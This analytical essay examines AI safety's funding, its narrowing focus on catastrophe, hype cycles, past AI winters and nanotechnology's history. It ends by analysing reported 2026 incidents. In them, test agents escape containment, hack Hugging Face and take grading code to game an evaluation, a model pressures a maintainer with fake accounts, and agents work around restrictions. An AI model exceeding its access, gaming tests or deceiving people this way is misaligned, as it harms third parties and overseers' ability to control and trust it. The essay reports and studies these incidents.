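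Grba, an artist and researcher in Belgrade, is harsher, and warns against "gambling intellectual and material resources" on imagined futures while immediate problems go unattended. But in a note to the same paper, Grba distinguishes existential risk studies from AI safety research, which Grba describes as work on present problems of building reliable systems. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of the conference safety papers, most of which concern existing systems. Some of the $412.5 million that Grba counts as speculation therefore paid for work that Grba considers legitimate.

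### Worry and budgets

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested one part of the charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They registered their plans in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then compared how worried the groups were about different risks.

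Participants were much more worried about AI's immediate harms than about catastrophe to begin with. The catastrophic headlines made them more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. This counts against the idea that worrying about extinction makes the public worry less about AI's immediate harms.

The experiments measured what people said soon after reading some headlines. Years of coverage might have a different effect, and Hoes and Gilardi did not study editors, who have to choose which story to run. More importantly, a person can worry about two things at once, but a ministry that hires ten specialists in biological weapons has money for ten fewer specialists in discrimination. Public concern may put pressure on a budget, but spending can easily differ from what the public worries about.

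A proper test of crowding out would track the money and people devoted to bias, privacy and working conditions, and check whether they grew more slowly where funders of extinction-risk research were active. None of these critics attempts this. The result would also depend on where the money would otherwise have gone. Coefficient supports about a dozen causes, including AI safety, so its growing interest in AI may draw money from its other causes, such as global health, rather than from research on biased algorithms.

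The charge is more convincing for resources that a rich donor can't increase, such as seats at a summit. Before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and campaigners, including trade unions, complained that the organisers had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. The summit's declaration did mention fairness, bias and privacy. O'Sullivan finds a similar imbalance in the executive order on AI that Trump later revoked, which covered civil rights and labour but placed its strongest duties on companies that train very large models.

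### One machine, all at once

The story may also have narrowed research in a way that surveys and budgets would not show. In its usual form, a single machine suddenly becomes superintelligent and overpowers humanity. Some of the papers that Bareis and colleagues reviewed describe AGI as a "momentary flash" on the way to superintelligence, or call the process unstoppable. Most treat AI as an independent agent and hardly mention the companies that own it. One exception compares uncontrolled AI with an economy in which firms already manipulate people for profit. That kind of harm has no single culprit and no clear beginning, so a researcher who starts from the takeover story may not think to look for it.

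In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) trace the effect of these ideas on how the field defines itself. Most researchers would agree that AI safety means preventing or reducing harm from AI systems, including bias, privacy and economic harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this the Safety Conception. They argue that in practice many researchers and organisations use a Catastrophic Conception, in which the field is mainly or only about disasters caused by future systems. They find it in MIRI's explanation of why safety research is needed, in the welcome page of a forum for alignment researchers, and in papers by prominent computer scientists.

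The narrower definition affects who gets published, funded and consulted. Suppose two teams run the same experiment on a current model, and only one adds that the result may help to control superintelligence. Under the Catastrophic Conception, only that team has done safety research, although its added claim depends on a separate assumption about how closely today's models resemble future ones. Researchers who already accept the story are the most likely to add it. Coefficient's Project Tailwind, for example, offers founders of new safety organisations from $200,000 to more than $200 million. According to Manifund, it automatically removes proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI.

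The boundary between "ethics" and "safety" also separates problems that have the same cause. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained such material. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want AI companies to stop separating their ethics and safety teams, and conferences to accept work on both kinds of harm.

Proponents of a broader field anticipate the worry that it would neglect catastrophe. They answer that funders should judge every project by how much harm it is likely to prevent, so work on catastrophes would still win funding when it met that standard. They suspect that it often would not. The standard is less neutral than it sounds, because the two camps disagree about how much harm a project is likely to prevent. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and someone who puts it near zero will rank the same proposals very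 differently, and a shared definition will not resolve that disagreement. A separate field can protect work on unlikely but terrible outcomes from losing out every year, but a field with a shared purpose would at least oblige each side to read the other's work.

The 2,328 conference papers on safety from 2019 to 2026 show how the research has divided. The table lists some of their subjects.

| Subject | Papers |
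|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 |
| Training models to behave as intended | 457 |
| Resistance to hostile or misleading inputs | 298 |
| Deliberate attempts to make models misbehave | 286 |
| Safety among many interacting AI systems | 45 |
| Scheming and deception by AI | 34 |
| Theory of ideal agents | 27 |
| Policy and governance | 26 |

Fewer than 2% of the papers are about systems with many AIs, which fits the suspicion that the story's choice of characters has limited the research. But even fewer are about scheming, the classic behaviour of the story's villain. Most are about making current models more reliable or finding out how they work. Policy papers would mostly appear elsewhere, so the count is a poor measure of governance research. It also separates ethics and fairness from safety, a boundary that is disputed.

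Fashion within a small community may explain research priorities as much as fiction does. One example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's inner workings in detail. According to Transformer, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of work on it misguided and attributed the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. If he is right, a few employers and funders chose the field's most popular subject without any influence from fiction.

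The story of a sudden takeover by one machine came first, but safety researchers have also written stories involving many people and AI systems. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, described a world that gradually loses control as it hands more decisions to systems that pursue measurable targets. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI replaces them, even if no machine plots against anyone. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit that expects to give up to $100 million this year across its causes, includes cooperation between advanced AI systems among its priorities.

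### The case for having started early

Defenders of the early focus reply that somebody had to start work before the problem was visible. Even O'Sullivan, who compares the early theory to medieval theology, concedes that it clarified questions about control and long-term risk that later informed more practical discussions. In 2015, Soares and colleagues wrote about agents with a reason to disable their off switch, ten years before experimenters reported that leading models sometimes interfered with attempts to shut them down. By then, researchers already had a name for this kind of problem and some idea of which simple remedies would fail.

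The best recent example is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which Redwood Research helped to investigate. Stan reports that Redwood depends on a grant from Coefficient, and Manifund puts its funding from Coefficient at more than $70 million over two years. Redwood therefore had skilled staff and money that did not come from OpenAI when an outside investigator was needed. It might not have existed if a few donors had not worried about superintelligence years earlier.

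The example supports the donors' decision to train people more than it supports the future they imagined. The intruders at Hugging Face were a swarm of agents in a badly contained test, not a single machine with a plan against humanity. By then MIRI, which had prepared longest for such a machine, had moved most of its effort from research to campaigning.

Preparation can also make people see what they expect. A paper described in Transformer compares current studies of AI scheming with research from about 50 years ago on whether apes could learn language. Those scientists wanted to find language, and they read too much into the animals' behaviour. Researchers who joined the field because they feared deceptive machines may make the same mistake, especially when most of their reviewers joined for the same reason.

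Useful preparation did not come only from people who worried about extinction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite proposals from 2020 and 2022 for auditing AI systems throughout their development and use. Some of the researchers behind these proposals are known for exposing bias in commercial software. An outsider investigating what went wrong inside an AI company needs such methods as well as a theory of why an agent might resist control.

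## Hype cycles and the credibility of AI safety

Donors and officials supported work on superintelligence because they found the warnings believable, but beliefs about a technology can change quickly. According to the hype cycle, a popular theory in business, they change in a predictable pattern that includes a period of disappointment. If AI followed this pattern, the disappointment would discredit people who had warned about very capable machines as well as those who had promised them.

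### Gartner's curve

Gartner, a technology consultancy, introduced the hype cycle in 1995 and uses it to advise companies on when to invest. The curve traces expectations over time through five phases:

1. In the technology trigger, a discovery or a first product attracts attention.
2. At the peak of inflated expectations, publicity runs far ahead of what the technology can do.
3. In the trough of disillusionment, the results disappoint people and most of them lose interest.
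4. On the slope of enlightenment, a smaller number of users learn what the technology is good for.
5. On the plateau of productivity, it becomes an ordinary tool.

The curve has no fixed timescale, which makes it hard to test. Gartner's *2002 Emerging Technologies Hype Cycle* (Fenn, 2002) described internet telephony as one of the "long-time trough residents" that were moving up. If a technology can stay in the trough for any number of years, nobody can tell whether it has failed or only stalled. Fenn also linked that year's crowded trough to the late-1990s investment boom, which suggests that the supply of money can matter as much as each technology's merits.

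It is also unclear what the curve measures. *The role of expectation in innovation evolution* (Shi and Herniman, 2023) points out that users of the curve sometimes treat the vertical axis as expectation and sometimes as visibility. Researchers usually count patents, news stories or web searches, but a scandal produces more news stories while lowering expectations.

Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the hype cycle in Gartner's own records and found inconsistencies. They suggested treating hype as a bump that may appear in a technology's ordinary life cycle. Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, found very different hype patterns in internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors. How well a field coped with disappointment depended on how expectations at different levels, such as hopes for one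 product and hopes for the whole field, affected one another.

*The Economist* tracked breakthrough technologies over time for an August 2024 article, *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*. It found that only about a fifth went from excitement through disappointment to wide use, and that about six in ten of those that fell into disappointment never recovered. If both figures describe the same group, only about half of the technologies went through disappointment at all, since the roughly 40% that recovered make up a fifth of the total.

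Expectations about new technologies do come in waves. Shi and Herniman cite a study of several thousand public statements about biofuels in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2008, which found signs of a hype cycle for all three fuels it covered. But according to *The Economist*'s figures, a technology in the trough is more likely to stay there than to recover, and excitement about AI is weak evidence of whether a collapse is coming.

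Chatbots were widely adopted earlier in the hype cycle than is usual. In Shi and Herniman's diagram of the hype cycle and the standard adoption curve, most of the hype comes before adoption begins. But according to Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, ChatGPT had gained 100 million users by February 2023, within three months of its release and while excitement was still growing. People who grew disillusioned with it had therefore often used it, whereas few people who lost faith in gene therapy had ever received it.

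### Earlier slumps in AI

Standard histories of AI describe two "winters", in the mid-1970s and the early 1990s, when funders stopped believing researchers' promises. In the University of Edinburgh thesis *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) compared these histories with documents from the time and 25 interviews with AI specialists in Britain, held between 2017 and 2019. Galanos concluded that the winter may be "a convenient fable", because much of the work continued under other names.

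Britain is the best example of AI research being funded after the name had lost its credibility. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a report for a government research council that criticised AI severely, and many people blame it for the first AI winter. A decade later the government responded to a Japanese computing project with the Alvey programme, which paid for a great deal of AI research, though researchers had to call it "intelligent knowledge-based systems". One of them told Galanos that research money had never been so plentiful again.

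Other interviewees placed the AI winters at different times or did not notice them. One studied and worked in an AI department during the supposed second winter without seeing one. Another experienced something like a winter in 2007 and 2008, when investors showed little interest in a fund run by AI.

The history of AI safety doesn't follow the standard dates closely either. Yudkowsky and his co-founders started their institute in 2000, early in the period from 1999 to 2008 that Galanos calls a "waiting game". The fear of superintelligence lasted for years without an AI boom, but it reached heads of government only during a boom.

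The interviews also show where some exaggeration comes from. A roboticist described a psychologist who wanted to study autistic children using a desktop robot. Technical colleagues told him not to promise speech recognition, because existing systems could not handle children's voices. The reviewers, who were social scientists, would not approve the project without it. In van Lente's cycle, researchers make a promise that sponsors then turn into a requirement, but here the sponsors also required the promise itself.

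One AI researcher defended the founders' bold predictions as "motivational statements" that politicians later mistook for forecasts. People who overstate a danger could use the same defence. In both cases, an official who acts on such a statement will not think of it as motivational when it turns out to be wrong.

Most of the interviewees had ties to a single robotics centre, and some were recalling events more than forty years old, so the thesis cannot show how AI researchers in general experienced the slumps. The interviewees' predictions were no better than other people's. The researcher who spoke of motivational statements thought that disappointment with self-driving cars would bring "a slowing down, but not a sharp cold winter", but within a few years ChatGPT set off the largest boom in the field's history.

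### Who made the current boom

Three recent studies attribute much of the excitement about AI to the people who promote it. All three face the difficulty of separating the effect of promotion from the effect of the technology's rapid improvement.

Bareis asked how chatbots became a public sensation. The study covered the websites of six chatbots, including archived versions; public statements by 17 prominent figures in technology, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Geoffrey Hinton and Nick Bostrom; and 86 articles published in the *New York Times* between November 2022 and August 2024. Bareis looked for recurring metaphors, stories and theatrical effects in this material, and found four main elements.

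Companies presented language models as sources of knowledge. ChatGPT's opening page read "Ask me anything", although the early version generated text from patterns in its training data and could not look anything up. Journalists then focused on uncanny behavior, such as Microsoft's Bing chatbot urging a reporter to leave his wife. His newspaper also portrayed the competition between companies as a battle. The open letters of 2023 went further and warned of human extinction.

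The *New York Times* used the language of battle more than the chief executives did, which complicates the idea that companies simply manipulated the public. Google's Sundar Pichai told the paper that the word "race" sometimes worried him.

Bareis defines hype as the emotional staging of claims that are "opportunistically exaggerated and implausible". Applying the theory therefore requires judging whether the claims were implausible, which close reading can't establish. In one of Bareis's examples, Ursula von der Leyen said in May 2025 that people had expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it the following year. Scientists and campaigners accused her of hyping AI. Yet AI has since moved decades ahead of the median researcher's forecast in mathematics, as Todd's scoring shows. "Human reasoning" is too vague to score, but her remark no longer looks like an obvious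 exaggeration.

Bareis also holds that people who create hype do not care whether what they say is true. A speaker who changed position as the facts changed, or who gave something up to speak, would be evidence against this. Hinton, who is on Bareis's list, gave up his job at Google in 2023 so that he could talk freely about the dangers of AI. That matters when deciding whom to believe, and grouping him with executives who sell chatbots hides it.

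*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) proposes that AGI has a distinct kind of hype, which it calls "deep hype". Ordinary hype depends on a sense that an opportunity is about to close, whereas deep hype promises to transform civilisation at some undefined point in the future, so hardly anything that happens now can refute it. The paper is theoretical and draws on statements and documents from leading promoters of AGI. It divides the uncertainties that sustain the promise into those about AGI itself (its nature, purpose, timing and value) and those about its effects on government, the economy, international relations, ethics and human survival.

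Promoters fill these gaps with what Belsunces Gonçalves calls sociotechnical fictions, imagined technologies that people inside science and industry describe through metaphors, prototypes and technical documents. Audiences do not recognise them as fiction because they come with scientific authority. Their vagueness also protects them, because promoters of AGI can move to another application or definition, whereas the makers of a new form of insulin have little room to redefine success if it fails. Such promises suit venture capitalists, who expect most of their investments to fail and look for a few enormous returns.

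A warning that AI will cause human extinction at some unspecified time is as hard to refute as a promise that it will cure all disease. But some people who make such claims have given dates and definitions. The AI Futures Project, for example, has published forecasts that others can grade. If such forecasters lost support after missing their dates, AGI would look more like ordinary hype.

Continued investment is poor evidence for deep hype, because investors also pay for products that sell. A better test would be what they do after a specific promise about AGI has clearly failed. According to the theory, promoters also portray regulation as obsolete. That fits some of them, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, but not Dario Amodei's proposal of November 2026 to let the government block dangerous training. One could reply, as David Sacks did, that market leaders ask for rules that protect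 them. But if both opposing regulation and requesting it count as support for the theory, no position on regulation could count against it.

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, takes a much smaller sample: two essays that company leaders published in autumn 2024. Altman's *The Intelligence Age* is about a thousand words long, and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* about ten times that. Barkett treats them as attempts to create a sociotechnical imaginary, a shared public vision of a desirable future that science is supposed to make possible. A close reading finds four moves in both:

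1. The writer disclaims the role of prophet and then makes prophecies. Amodei criticises people who talk about AI like a prophet leading others to salvation, and goes on to predict a doubled human lifespan.
2. The arrival of powerful AI appears as the next stage of history instead of the result of decisions by companies and investors. Altman's version runs from the Stone Age to the "Intelligence Age".
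3. The writer admits the risks but does not let them change the conclusion.
4. The company seems necessary to the good future, although the essay hardly mentions it and says nothing of competitors, revenue or investors.

Rival companies with different cultures had a reason to tell different stories. Barkett therefore argues that the structure their essays share comes at least partly from their position as private firms that need public authority for what they do. Barkett also acknowledges that the companies may have imitated each other, and that the study shows how the essays work, not whether readers believe them.

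Barkett suggests studying Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which would test the claim about position, but essays by people with no company to promote would test it better. In his 1993 essay, Vinge already treated superhuman machines as close to unstoppable, compared them with the rise of humankind, and acknowledged frightening outcomes without changing his forecast. If most writing about the far future of AI has these features, a chief executive's essay has them because of its genre.

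Barkett's third move is also open to question. Barkett argues that a real concession should narrow the claims that follow it. Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve, such as the speed of experiments, and then predicts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. He says he is open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in that time but does not predict it. Barkett is right that no model produced these numbers, but the limits seem to have narrowed the forecast. The fourth move is easier to verify and less excusable, since a reader of either essay would learn almost nothing about how the author's company makes money.

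### "Straight out of science fiction"

Amodei wrote that he wanted to avoid "sci-fi baggage", by which he meant uploaded minds, space exploration and "general cyberpunk vibes". Barkett notes that Amodei objected to the associations these images carry but kept predictions that were just as radical. The associations are a practical problem because people often dismiss a warning about AI as science fiction without examining it further.

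Calling AI risk science fiction can be a claim about where the idea came from, which has no bearing on whether it is true. It can also express a more reasonable suspicion, that people believe in the danger because they have seen it so vividly on a screen. That suspicion is a good reason to check the argument, but not a substitute for checking it. Some supporters of AI safety have replied that Vernor Vinge was a professor of computer science as well as a novelist. This doesn't help much, because a professor's forecast needs evidence too.

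Eden writes that critics often attack film plots and attribute them to researchers who have explicitly rejected them. In *The Matrix*, machines farm human bodies for electricity, although keeping people alive would take far more energy than they produced. The serious hypotheses include no such claims. According to Eden, they combine superintelligence, accelerating change and a break in history, and most people who discuss the dangers expect machines to be indifferent to humans, not hostile. He compares this to how people treat other species. Farmers keep pigs in cramped cages because customers like bacon, and hunters wiped out the sea mink without intending to.

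The reply shows that some critics have attacked the wrong claim, but not whether the right one is any stronger. A machine that is indifferent to people is less like a film villain than one that hates them, but that doesn't show that anybody will build it. To separate scientific accounts from the rest, Eden uses *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2013 volume he helped edit, some of whose contributors called belief in the singularity religious. He also recommends "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" as a more compelling guide to the danger than the *Terminator* films, so part of his quarrel is about which story people should have in mind.

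Eden worried most that ridicule would make the whole debate seem illegitimate. He mentioned an American think tank that called Musk and Stephen Hawking "luddites". In nanotechnology, a similar campaign by much more eminent critics largely succeeded.

### How nanotechnology got rid of its robots

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler described tiny machines that could build almost anything by positioning molecules, including copies of themselves. His warning that such machines might escape and consume the living world started the fear of grey goo. In 2000, a few months after the US government announced a large nanotechnology programme, Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* that some research of this kind should stop. The newly funded field was now publicly associated with catastrophe.

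Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that a machine could not assemble things atom by atom, because its fingers would be too fat for the space available and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler answered that his designs had no such fingers, and that living cells already contain molecular machines that build proteins. In their last exchange, published in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003, Smalley told Drexler that he and the people around him had "scared our children". By then the argument was about the reputation of chemistry as well as what was physically possible.

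Smalley's side won the dispute over what the field should study. A House bill had called for a study of molecular manufacturing, Drexler's subject, but the law Congress passed in November 2003 called for a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves without any robot. A National Research Council panel still discussed Drexler's proposals in its 2006 report, and concluded that nobody could reliably predict what molecular manufacturing would be able to do.

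Nanotechnology gained a respectable identity and could turn to existing hazards, which toxicologists can test, unlike machines that nobody has built. *Expansions of Nanotechnology*, by Van Lente, Coenen and colleagues, introduces a study by Frederick Klaessig of the regulation of nano-silver, tiny particles of silver that kill bacteria. Klaessig found that health and safety questions, once peripheral to nanotechnology, had become central to it.

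Klaessig's study also suggests that, as priorities changed, the field may have left some questions as "undone science", which nobody is paid to answer, and forgotten data that researchers once accepted. Forty years after Drexler's book, nobody has built a general-purpose molecular assembler. This could be because Smalley was right about the chemistry or because hardly anyone had the money to try. Engineering analysis was enough to correct the fear of grey goo, without ridicule. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix used it to argue that molecular factories would not need machines that roam about and copy themselves, so grey goo was unlikely to arise by accident.

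Promoters did not give up the robot entirely. Van Lente and colleagues describe the "nanolouse", a well-known picture of a tiny robot treating blood cells, which people used to represent nanotechnology and attract money for it. They also report a double standard that the sociologist Arie Rip had noticed. People applied the word "nano" to a huge range of revolutionary research when they discussed its promises, but treated the same technologies as no longer very revolutionary when they discussed risks.

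AI differed in both respects. Leaders of AI companies have described the risks as well as the benefits as revolutionary, which is one reason Bareis distrusts them. Leading AI scientists also did not unite against the alarming scenario. When Galanos did the interviews, the best-known warnings came from outsiders such as Hawking and Musk, and Galanos complained that specialists were largely missing from the debate. But Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the 2023 statement about extinction. Hinton has since won a Nobel Prize, so AI's counterpart to Smalley is among those giving the warning.

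MIRI tried a mild version of what the chemists did by removing "Singularity" from its name. But dropping the subject would have been much harder in AI than in nanotechnology, because AI researchers were building more capable systems every year and could test them for the behaviour the stories described.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face. METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored rather than stealing the answers. According to an OpenAI statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents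 also built on the work of others to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers. They changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code.

Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by Claude models between July and September. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

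A more troubling case occurred in July, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. With internet access on and its cyber safeguards off, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports what happened when the institute replayed the scenario under different conditions. Telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful.

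The replay is the best evidence about motives, because the British institute changed one fact and measured the result. It weakens the most reassuring explanation, that the model attacked only because it thought nothing was real. What the agents wrote is less reliable evidence, since a model's account of its reasons may be incomplete. The three investigators also had different interests. METR was examining another organisation's agents, Anthropic its own product, and the British institute a failure in its own test.

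None of the three reported hatred of people or a fear of being switched off, the usual motives in films. The behaviour is much closer to the indifference that Eden described, and to Wiener's fable of a servant who carries out a task without regard for anything else. It also partly fits Omohundro's argument, because knowing how a test is scored helps with almost any goal an agent might have in it. The long-term plan doesn't fit, because the agents were trying to do well in an evaluation and no investigator found that they wanted power for anything beyond it.

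Their escapes were also more mundane than those in the stories. Vinge had imagined a prisoner who escapes by thinking millions of times faster than the guards. Anthropic's models had an internet connection they were not meant to have, and the British institute had left a connection on. OpenAI's agents did get past real barriers, but hundreds of them worked together to do it. Vinge was right that people would fail to keep such systems contained, but these failures did not require superhuman intelligence.

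The security tests exaggerate the problem in one respect, because testers asked the agents to attack something. Agents have also misbehaved without such instructions. In October Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. *Fortune* reported that one small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

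These events made the older warnings more credible than arguments had. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot", and Amodei cited it in September as one of his reasons for slowing down. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. Companies whose chief executives have publicly warned of disaster, as Altman did when he signed the 2023 statement about extinction, may find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected a smaller one. Bareis suggests that the warnings were only a way of attracting attention, but they may end up costing the companies money.

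How much the incidents should change someone's mind depends on what that person already believed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone was undecided about whether capable agents would break out of their limits to finish a task. If events like these had a 70% chance of happening by 2026 if agents would do this, and a 5% chance if they would not, the incidents raise the probability that they would from 50% to about 93%. Now suppose the same person accepts that agents are reckless, but gives only a 10% chance to the stronger view that they will eventually try to take control from people. If the incidents had a 60% chance given recklessness alone and an 80% chance given the stronger view, the probability of the stronger view rises only to about 13%. The same news can therefore settle one argument and barely affect another. The incidents provide almost no evidence about the intelligence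 explosion, since none of the agents was building a better successor.

The British institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less often in the replayed scenario and more often said that they were being tested. The drop in attacks could mean that the models have learned to respect other people's computers or that they have learned to recognise a test, and the institute's figures on attacks don't show which.
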